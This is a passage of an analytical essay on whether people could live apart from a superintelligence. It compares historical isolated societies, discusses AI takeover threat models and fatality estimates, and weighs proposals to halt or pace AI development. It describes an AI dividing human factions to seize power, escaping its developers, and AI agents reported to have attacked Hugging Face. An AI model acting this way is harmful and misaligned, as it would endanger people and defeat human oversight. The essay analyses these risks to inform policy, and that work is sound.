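Some Incas lived apart from the Spaniards for a while. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet emperor, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He failed to retake the capital and withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains. An independent Inca court survived there until 1572, when the Spaniards sent an army to end it.

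### Are the conquests a precedent for an AI takeover?

Kokotajlo thinks these conquests make it more plausible that a small AI could take over the world without enormously better technology. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, he argues, they probably would not have conquered Mexico, so weapons alone can't explain the result. He suggests the Spaniards' other advantage was experience, which gave them a better idea of how to divide their opponents, when to break a promise and how much people would tolerate. An AI with a similar advantage might win by advising one side in a human conflict and gradually becoming the real ruler.

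Commenters objected that disease explained much of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo replied with a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and no plague helped him. Even if disease had killed 90% of the Aztec empire's 6 million people, the survivors would have outnumbered 1,000 Spaniards by 600 to one.

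This calculation assumes that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength. It might keep much less, because the dead would include commanders, farmers and officials whom everyone else relied on. This objection is convincing for the Incas, whose civil war probably began because of an epidemic. It is weaker for the Aztecs, who still had enough warriors to defend their capital for more than two months.

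Cortés's native allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. If the two armies at Tenochtitlan were about equal, Cortés showed that 1,000 people can end up in charge of a rebellion that was already likely, not that they can defeat millions. That is still worrying, since an AI could also look for groups with grievances and offer them help. But such groups would have to exist and trust the AI, and people might be warier of allying with it if they knew what happened to Cortés's allies.

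### Adopting the rival's technology

The Spaniards did not always win, even in the Americas. In southern Chile, the Mapuche captured Spanish horses and became skilled cavalry. After an uprising that began in 1598, they drove the Spaniards out of the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. The Mapuche kept most of that land until the Chilean army occupied it in the second half of the nineteenth century.

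Japan made a similar choice after Perry's visits. At first the weapons it imported did little to keep foreigners out. Romanchev explains that the Japanese used them against one another in the civil war that brought down the old government in 1868. The new Meiji government then copied Western armies, shipyards, railways and schools. It introduced conscription in 1873, defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and by 1911 had freed itself from the unequal treaties that Western countries had imposed.

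Japan kept foreign rulers out by becoming more like the foreign powers, but its old ruling class, the warriors, lost heavily. The government ended their privileges and in 1876 restricted the wearing of swords to soldiers, police and a few others. Many former warriors rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them.

Ethiopia kept its independence mainly by buying weapons. Italy claimed the country as a protectorate under an 1889 treaty, whose Italian and Amharic versions differed on that point. Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim and collected modern rifles and artillery from several European suppliers, including Italy. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian-led force of fewer than 20,000, killing around 6,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

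Rifles protected Ethiopia only while Italy had nothing much better. In 1935 Italy invaded again, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941. Unlike Japan, Ethiopia had never built the industry to keep up with its rival. A society that adopts a dominant technology for protection therefore has to keep adopting it as it advances, and is no longer really living without it.

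### Living apart under someone else's protection

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have managed to refuse some technologies while living next to people who use them. Unintended Consequences' *The Strong Do What They Can*, a blog post from 2023, puts their number at 360,000. Community leaders consider how each invention would affect family and religious life, and sometimes allow it with limits. According to Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), some communities allow telephones but keep them in sheds, so calls don't interrupt life at home. Some Amish workshops also have sophisticated tools powered by compressed air.

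This arrangement lasts because the church enforces its rules and the United States lets the Amish live differently. Adults who join the church promise to follow its rules, and members may shun those who break them. Congress exempted the Amish from the national pension system in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to stay in school after the eighth grade.

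The Amish refuse to fight, as the Moriori did, but they can live peacefully because the state is prepared to use force on their behalf. If armed settlers tried to take an Amish farm, the police would probably stop them, and the farmer could go to court.

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, depend on India in much the same way, though they may not know it. Perhaps 50 to 200 of them live there, and they usually threaten or attack visitors. In 1880 a British party kidnapped six islanders. The two adults soon died, probably of disease, and the British returned the four children with gifts. Indian officials and anthropologists occasionally visited with coconuts and other presents from 1967 until the 1990s, when the government gave up trying to establish regular contact.

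India now forbids anyone to go near the island. In 2018 islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. The police arrested people who had helped him and did not try to punish the islanders. Bows and arrows would not stop the Indian navy, so the islanders' separation depends on India continuing to think it should leave them alone.

### When separation lasted

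Four conditions helped these societies stay apart: distance, having little that outsiders wanted, a stronger power that tolerated or protected them, and an internal authority that could enforce its rules.

| Society | Distance or terrain | What outsiders wanted | The stronger power | Authority within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1639–1853 | Far from Europe and America | Little until the 1850s | Mostly stayed away, then sent warships | Strong |
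| Moriori, until 1835 | 767 km of open sea | Seals, then land | Britain received a warning but did nothing | Strong, but opposed to fighting |
| Incas of Vilcabamba, 1537–72 | Forested mountains | An end to a rival court | Spain negotiated, then invaded | An emperor with loyal followers |
| Amish | None | Little beyond ordinary trade | The United States protects them | Strong |
| North Sentinel | Reefs and rough seas | Little | India protects them | Unknown |

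The Amish show that a society doesn't need to be remote if it has a protector. The Moriori were very remote and had strong rules of their own, but neither helped once somebody wanted their land and could reach it. Internal authority is the only one of the four conditions that a society can create by itself. It can stop members from bringing in a forbidden technology, but it can't stop an invader unless it also organises a defence.

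The other three conditions can disappear even if the isolated society doesn't change. New ships can shorten the journey, a new industry can make the coastline valuable, or a new government can drop a promise of protection. People who hoped to live apart from a superintelligence would have to ask whether any of these conditions would last.

Societies also stayed separate longest where the stronger side faced limits. Spain took 35 years to conquer Vilcabamba, partly because an expedition into the mountains was expensive and Spain had other priorities.

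### How the choice of cases affects the answer

These cases are not a random sample, and a different selection could suggest a more hopeful or a gloomier story. Unintended Consequences lists five island peoples, including the Moriori, who suffered conquest or colonisation. But it drew them from a list of isolated peoples who had met "an entering force", which excluded any people whom outsiders had left alone.

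Suppose 100 peoples were isolated in 1800, outsiders invaded 20 of them during the next century, and 15 of those 20 lost most of their population. A historian who studied only the invasions would conclude that isolation ended in disaster 75% of the time, when the true figure for the century would be 15%.

Looking only at survivors makes separation seem more successful than it was. The Amish are easy to study because they still exist, but many other groups tried to set up separate communities in nineteenth-century America, and most soon broke up. The New Harmony community in Indiana lasted about two years.

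Kokotajlo considered whether he had cherry-picked his conquerors. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and then found Afonso, which is better than choosing all three because they fitted. However, he was looking for a successful conqueror, so he was unlikely to find counterexamples like the Mapuche. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden, one of the most important ports in his plan, in 1513. The cases are also not fully independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

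A fairer method is to choose a whole set of societies before looking at what happened to them. The Andaman Islands, which include North Sentinel, allow a very small test of this kind. Four groups lived there when Britain set up a penal colony in 1858. The Great Andamanese, who lived closest to the colony, fell from several thousand people to about 50 today. The Onge, on an island further south, had regular contact later and fell from nearly 700 in 1901 to little more than 100. The Jarawa fought off outsiders until the late 1990s and now number several hundred, although a busy road runs through their forest. The Sentinelese are the only one of the four groups that still lives apart.

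Of these four peoples, those who avoided contact longest fared best, which supports the view that distance matters. But the Jarawa and the Sentinelese were also the most hostile to visitors, and four cases are too few to tell how much their survival depended on armed resistance and how much on living where the British had little reason to go.

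## Could people live apart from a superintelligence?

Some societies stayed apart from a stronger one because they were far away, had little that it wanted, enforced their own rules or had its protection. People hoping to live apart from a superintelligence would need similar conditions, and their chances would depend on whom the AI served. The people it served and their governments would decide whom to leave alone, or the AI would decide if it served nobody.

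### Refuges on Earth

The mildest proposal is for communities to choose how much AI they use. A columnist for Prospect found that an AI tool might be as good as he was at summarising documents, and much faster. He suggested that academics copy the Amish habit of evaluating a technology before adopting it, because students who relied on such tools might never learn to read carefully. He was proposing selective use, but a community could follow the same process and refuse AI altogether.

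A country could try to live apart from a superintelligence by closing its network. North Korea already limits most of its computer users to a domestic network. A closed network would block AI services run from abroad, but someone could still carry an open-weight model across the border on a disk.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, planned a bunker for the day when machines became smarter than people, according to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025).

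### Would Mars be far enough?

Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, wants to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that he explained this to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, over lunch in about 2012. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless.

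Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), describes the same lunch slightly differently in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. In his version, Hassabis told Musk to add AI to his list of threats to humanity. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. Isaacson doesn't mention the remark about AI following people to Mars, so the Times is the better source for it.

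The investor Peter Thiel says that Musk came to believe only in 2024 that AI would follow people to Mars (UnHerd, 2025). This fits Isaacson's account of a conversation in March 2023, when Musk was still wondering whether there was time to build a colony there before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth.

Hassabis was right that distance would give little protection. Settlers would need more than six months to reach Mars, but a laser link carrying 25 million bits per second could send a one-terabyte AI model there in less than four days. The model would need a powerful computer on Mars, and cautious settlers might refuse to have one. But a superintelligence could also send its own machines, which would not need air or food. The colony would probably depend on spare parts from Earth for decades.

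### If the superintelligence serves some people

An AI under human control could make a society so rich that it could easily afford to let a few communities live differently, as the United States does with the Amish. In a comment on *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about dismantling the Sun for its resources, one reader expects even a vaguely democratic society to leave the Sun alone, because most people will want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. A dictator with a superintelligence might give less weight to what those people want.

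A country that refused AI would be in a harder position than a small community, because it would have to defend itself. If its neighbours had weapons designed by a superintelligence, it would be as exposed as Japan was when Perry's steamships arrived, and good control of its own network would not protect it from them. It could rely on an ally that used AI, or use AI in its own army and keep it out of civilian life.

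Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, expects isolation to become more tempting and much easier. He assumes that AIs don't take over, that no small group seizes power and that governments share the new wealth. Even then, he argues, the outside world could become frightening. AIs could test new ideas and entertainment on the public far faster than human writers can, and keep whatever holds people's attention.

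Manipulators would also target people who were not worth the effort before. If a con artist had to do $5,000 worth of work to study one victim, it would make sense to choose only people who might lose more than that. If an AI could do the work for $5, almost everyone would be worth studying.

The evidence for such powerful manipulation is mixed so far. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested was far more persuasive when it argued openly than when it argued covertly, but it wasn't trying to take anyone's money.

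AI would also help people cut themselves off from the outside world. A religious community could ask for thousands of novels that reflected its values and were as gripping as bestsellers. It could have an AI tutor that taught university-level calculus and never mentioned evolution, and a monitor that read every message a child received. Children who leave closed communities today often struggle to find good jobs, but this would matter less if nobody needed to work. If medicine also stopped people from ageing, the elders who made the rules might never hand over control to a younger generation.

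Shlegeris is troubled by how well this could work. He imagines a pastor who asks an AI how to protect his congregation's faith and follows its advice on filters and lessons. In the year 3000, the congregation's children still learn that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old and have no way to come across the evidence against it.

Some of Shlegeris's friends are more hopeful, because they think people who reflected carefully would want to hear the arguments against their beliefs. Shlegeris doubts this and expects most people to put a belief central to their identity above any general principle about seeking the truth. He thinks that if their AI questioned the belief, they would switch to an AI that didn't.

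He may be underestimating how many people would get curious over a thousand years, but his worry about the children doesn't depend on that, because unlike their parents, they would not have chosen this life.

A community like this would also be less independent than it looked, because the AI it used to keep other people out would choose everything its members read. Whoever controlled that AI could change the community's beliefs without anyone inside noticing. A community that refused AI completely would avoid this danger, but it would have to do all its own filtering against much better manipulators.

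### If the superintelligence serves nobody

With no human owners to appeal to, people could try to hide. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament, who thought the most common argument against extinction was that killing nearly everyone would be hard. People in shelters and remote places might well survive a war or a pandemic that an AI started. But shelters are meant for disasters that end, and after a takeover the AI would still be there when the food ran out. It could also keep searching for them for years.

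A superintelligence might have a good reason to search for survivors. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. To be left alone, survivors would therefore have to pose no threat to the AI, as well as be of no use to it. A commenter replied that the AI could keep several superintelligent guards for every living person using a trivial amount of its resources. A community without computers would need even less guarding, so strict rules against technology might slightly improve its chances of survival, but only if the AI had some reason to let people live.

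Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave people alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that having plenty of energy would not be enough to make an AI give up even a little of it. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of $170 billion, then the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford to.

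An AI might be content with far less than all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that keep working on hard problems, and each new model has to be better at this than the last. This is a good reason to think somebody would eventually build an ambitious AI, but it isn't evidence about whether that AI would care about people at all.

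Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, thinks this is the question that matters. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on endangered species, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for keeping people alive or for getting rid of them would decide what the AI does. Christiano thinks training is messy enough to produce either preference.

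Soares replies that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared a little about "something kinda like humans" might replace people with a version it preferred.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people. It might care about them itself or expect a reward from others who did, such as aliens it met later.

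A slight motive might still not be enough. Rival AIs in a race for resources might not be able to afford even a short delay, an impatient AI might refuse to wait, and any AI might simply never get round to such a small priority. Greenblatt puts the chance that something like this goes wrong at about 20%, so the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is roughly

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7.

He then adds the people an AI might kill to win. Altogether, he expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

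Other people reach very different figures from similar reasoning. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, because people would fight back instead of dying passively as industry expanded around them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that everyone would die, as they write on their book's website in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*

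Nobody has data that could settle this, and I would not put much weight on any of the percentages.

Both sides agree that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, and that an AI with no reason to spare them would not. These points matter most for whether people could live apart from it.

### Why trade does not guarantee survival

Trade could give an AI a selfish reason to leave people alone. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could probably wipe out but choose to protect because bees pollinate crops. The economic principle of comparative advantage also shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

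Suppose a superintelligence shares a valley with a village. In an hour, the AI can make 100 designs or 20 baskets, while the village can make one design or one basket. The AI therefore gives up five designs for each basket it makes, while the village gives up only one.

They agree to trade at three designs per basket. In a ten-hour day, the village makes 10 baskets and trades them for 30 designs, three times as many as it could have made itself. The AI could make 50 designs in the time it would need to make those baskets, so it gains 20 designs by trading.

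This shows that both do better by trading than by ignoring each other. But suppose the AI could instead cover the village's fields with solar panels and computers, and make 1,000 more designs a day.

| What the AI does | Its daily gain, in designs |
|---|---|
| Ignores the village | 0 |
| Trades at three designs per basket | 20 |
| Gets the baskets for nothing | 50 |
| Takes the land | 1,000 |

The village can't solve this by lowering its price. Even if it gave its baskets away, they would be worth only a twentieth of what the AI could make with the land and sunlight. The AI does better by sparing the village only if

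*T* + *F* + *K* > *L*,

where *T* is its gain from trade, *F* is what it would cost to seize and hold the land, *K* is how much it values the villagers for their own sake, and *L* is what it could make with the land. Here *T* is 20 and *L* is 1,000, so *F* and *K* together would have to exceed 980. A superintelligence might find the village very easy to seize, which would leave almost everything to *K*.

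Yudkowsky makes the same argument with horses. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both parties go on existing, but it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough to keep it alive. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, defends the more hopeful view. He argues in an earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so the two can specialise and trade. He accepts that this is "not a mathematical deduction" and that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone enough to eat. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the economics writer Noah Smith, who is also optimistic about jobs, makes an exception for cases in which people and AIs compete for a scarce resource such as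 energy. A superintelligence that wanted all the sunlight would be competing with people for such a resource.

The village would do much better if someone enforced its property rights. It could rent out half its fields for up to 500 designs a day and live far more comfortably than it did by selling baskets. A village that rented its land would not gain in this way, because it would have to outbid an AI willing to pay up to 1,000 designs a day. Communities that hope to live apart from a superintelligence that serves some people should therefore try to own their land, and preferably their energy supply too.

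### What a boundary can keep out

A community can keep out products, media and visitors. Its members can then go on farming, worshipping and teaching their children in their own way, and can form some of their opinions without an AI's influence. All of this depends on somebody outside keeping the peace.

Heat would cross any boundary. Christiano thinks that pollution and climate damage from rapid industrial growth are a likelier danger than an AI blocking out the Sun. People now use about one six-thousandth as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. After about 13 doublings, industry would be releasing as much heat as the Sun supplies, and the Earth would have to radiate twice as much to stay in balance. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the average surface temperature would rise from 288 kelvin to about

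288 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 342 kelvin,

or from 15°C to about 69°C. This rough estimate leaves out any change in clouds or greenhouse gases.

An AI that cared slightly about people might not prevent this. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer. In either case, the survivors would live outside the AI's economy, but they would be confined and dependent on the AI.

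A community cannot protect its land or its people by refusing to use AI. A remote village that had never owned a computer would face the same dangers as everyone else, and would have less influence over the companies and governments that could prevent them.

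## What is the case for halting development before superintelligence?

Refusing to use AI doesn't protect a village from a superintelligence built elsewhere. The village's best defence is to influence whether one gets built, and that may be everyone's best defence. Any containment that lets people use an AI also gives it some way to affect the outside world. Kill switches work best when people know which machines the AI is running on, and existing tools might not defeat one that had spread across the world. Supporters of a halt conclude that people should stop development while they still have the advantage over AI.

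### A mistake nobody could correct

The case for a halt can hold even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned, and that later remedies would fail half the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 10%. To lower it to 1%, the remedies could fail only 5% of the time. It would also be hard to confirm that they were that reliable, because nobody can test remedies on a superintelligence before one exists. A halt avoids the entire 10% risk for as long as it lasts.

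A halt also leaves more options open than continuing development does. If it proves unnecessary, governments can lift it and developers can resume work, whereas people who had lost control of a superintelligence might never get another choice.

But a halt only delays development, and if nothing has improved when it ends, the 10% risk will remain. A halt also isn't completely reversible, because people who die during it of a disease that AI would have cured can't be brought back. The case for a halt therefore depends on how much safer the extra time would make people and what they would lose by waiting.

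### Why a training site is easier to find than an escaped AI

Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 of them use 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs a large grid connection, and satellites can photograph it during construction. After training, inspectors would have to look for copies of the weights, which could be in far more places.

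A limit on training could leave most computer owners alone. Suppose governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations but let anyone own 16 advanced chips without inspection. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. A site with 16,000 chips would reach it in less than two days. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites.

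This advantage is shrinking, though, because developers also improve their models by giving them more time to think and by having them do AI research. From outside the building, that work may look much like serving ordinary customers.

### Four proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying on threats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) asks for a slower pace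 and says explicitly that he is not asking for a halt. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it restricts | How others check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | None, since the ban would start at once | Development of superintelligence | Left open | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
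| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the US and China agrees | Large training runs and dangerous research | Tracking chips and checking their use | When development can proceed without the risks |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A rival tries to dominate others through AI | The rival's project | Spying | No set end |
| Amodei | None, since Anthropic has already begun | The pace of improvement | Outside evaluators inside each company | No set end |

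The Statement has a wide range of supporters, probably in part because it does not answer the hard questions. It includes no procedure for deciding whether scientists agree, and no penalty for a country that goes ahead with development anyway.

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty for governments that don't trust one another. It would leave people free to use current, safe AI. Besides limiting training, it would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer and research that makes the treaty harder to verify. The latter would presumably include a method for training a leading model on thousands of scattered home computers. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

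*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar idea, a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to restrain one another without a treaty. A country that saw a rival close to dominance could threaten to sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires no trust, but each side has to know what the other is doing. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents. A foreign intelligence service could easily do worse, and its government might then miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one.

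Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

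### Why AI companies asked to slow down

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he had two reasons to ask for a slower pace. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

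Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

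He and supporters of a long halt disagree mainly about this estimate. Slowing down may be enough if two years of research would make a superintelligence safe, but if it would take 20, a slower pace would only postpone the disaster. Nobody can reliably tell which figure is closer, and a fixed delay could end before researchers found out.

Others in the industry had been moving toward the same position. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to develop the means to pace AI progress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The number of signatures later passed 1,350.

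Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared and promised similar outside oversight. Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, wrote that "Dario is right." The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic after working at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

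President Donald Trump rejected the call the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible, but said that "very negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could protect the company's lead. This conflict of interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone outside the companies to set the pace of development.

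### What governments have done since

Trump did agree to a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI. The two governments set it up in late September, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was due to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel does not restrict development, but it could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, whose players wanted a private line to China.

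On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" to mean any AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
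3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the other three.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Its use of outside auditors resembles Amodei's first step, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

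The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping called for joint work to keep AI "always" under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

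In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published later that month, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Would rivals keep going?

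The most common objection to a halt is that it would stop only the people who obeyed it. Amodei argued in January that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would continue, since AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement.

The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous the rivals think superintelligence would be. Suppose two countries can each race or halt. Each values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a halt by both at 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 60 on average. But any race, even by one country alone, may end in a catastrophe worth 0 to both.

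| What the countries do | Value if the risk is 30% | Value if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 60 each | 60 each |
| Both race | 42 each | 30 each |
| One races alone | 70 for the racer, 14 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |

At a 30% risk, both countries prefer a joint halt to a race, but either could gain 10 by secretly breaking the agreement. Above a 40% risk, a country would lose by breaking it, and at 50% the loss would be 10. Even then, neither country would want to halt alone, so each would need some assurance that the other would halt too.

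Even imperfect verification can make up for a lower estimate of the risk. Suppose the risk is 30% and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, after which both countries race. Cheating is then worth 70(1 − *d*) + 42*d*, which is less than 60 if *d* is above about 36%. A real government would want a much higher chance of detection, because the side that obeyed could lose a great deal before it discovered the cheating.

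In the example, leaders who think the risk is zero have no reason to halt, because a joint halt and a joint race are both worth 60 and racing alone is worth 100. Trump's remark that the feared events "won't happen" is therefore a more serious obstacle to a treaty than any shortage of inspectors. Xi's statements are somewhat more encouraging, but a general call for human control falls far short of opening Chinese data centres to inspection.

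### Chips and ideas that pile up

A badly designed halt could make the eventual danger worse. If companies stopped training but factories kept making chips, the first training run after the halt could be far larger than the last one before it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a reading list, includes an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, a two-year halt would end with

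2^(24/7) ≈ 11

times as much compute. Suppose researchers also found better methods that cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Two years of that would be worth another factor of nine, so developers could jump ahead by nearly 100 times. They would have skipped the intermediate models whose failures might have warned them.

These numbers are too high for a halt that also covered chip production and research. Chip makers would probably expand more slowly if nobody could train larger models, though existing AI services would still need chips. Researchers would also find it harder to improve their methods without large experiments. Governments could lift the halt in stages, perhaps doubling the size limit on training runs each year, and check the results before each increase.

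Restricting research would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, but a long halt might fail without it. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in ten years. A good gaming computer could do that in less than a week. By then, a limit on compute could work only if governments were willing to inspect people's homes.

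### Who would enforce a halt?

Enforcing a halt would require someone to inspect data centres, forbid certain experiments and punish violations. Those powers would be easy to abuse. A government could call a critic's research dangerous, or inspect a foreign company to steal its designs. It could also run a secret project while shutting down everyone else's. If officials restricted training but let the leading companies keep selling their existing models, they would protect those companies from new competitors.

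Supporters of a halt can reply that a race also concentrates power, since the winner might control a superintelligence. That comparison favours a halt if inspectors have narrow powers and answer to several governments, but much less so if one country enforces the rules on others or the ban on research grows as methods improve. The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe needs no world inspectorate, but it leaves the most powerful states to decide for themselves which projects may continue.

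Companies can't easily solve this problem among themselves, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which exists to stop them from limiting what they offer customers. Amodei has asked Washington for a waiver, so even his voluntary plan needs the government's help.

### What would a delay cost?

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A halt might therefore lead to millions of preventable deaths. A simple formula can compare the harm of waiting with the reduction in risk.

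Count a good long-term future as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and *q* the chance if they wait *T* years. Each year of waiting loses a fraction *r* of the future's value, for example because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation first. Going ahead is worth 1 − *p*, and waiting is worth about (1 − *q*)(1 − *rT*). Waiting is better if

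*p* − *q* > *rT*(1 − *q*).

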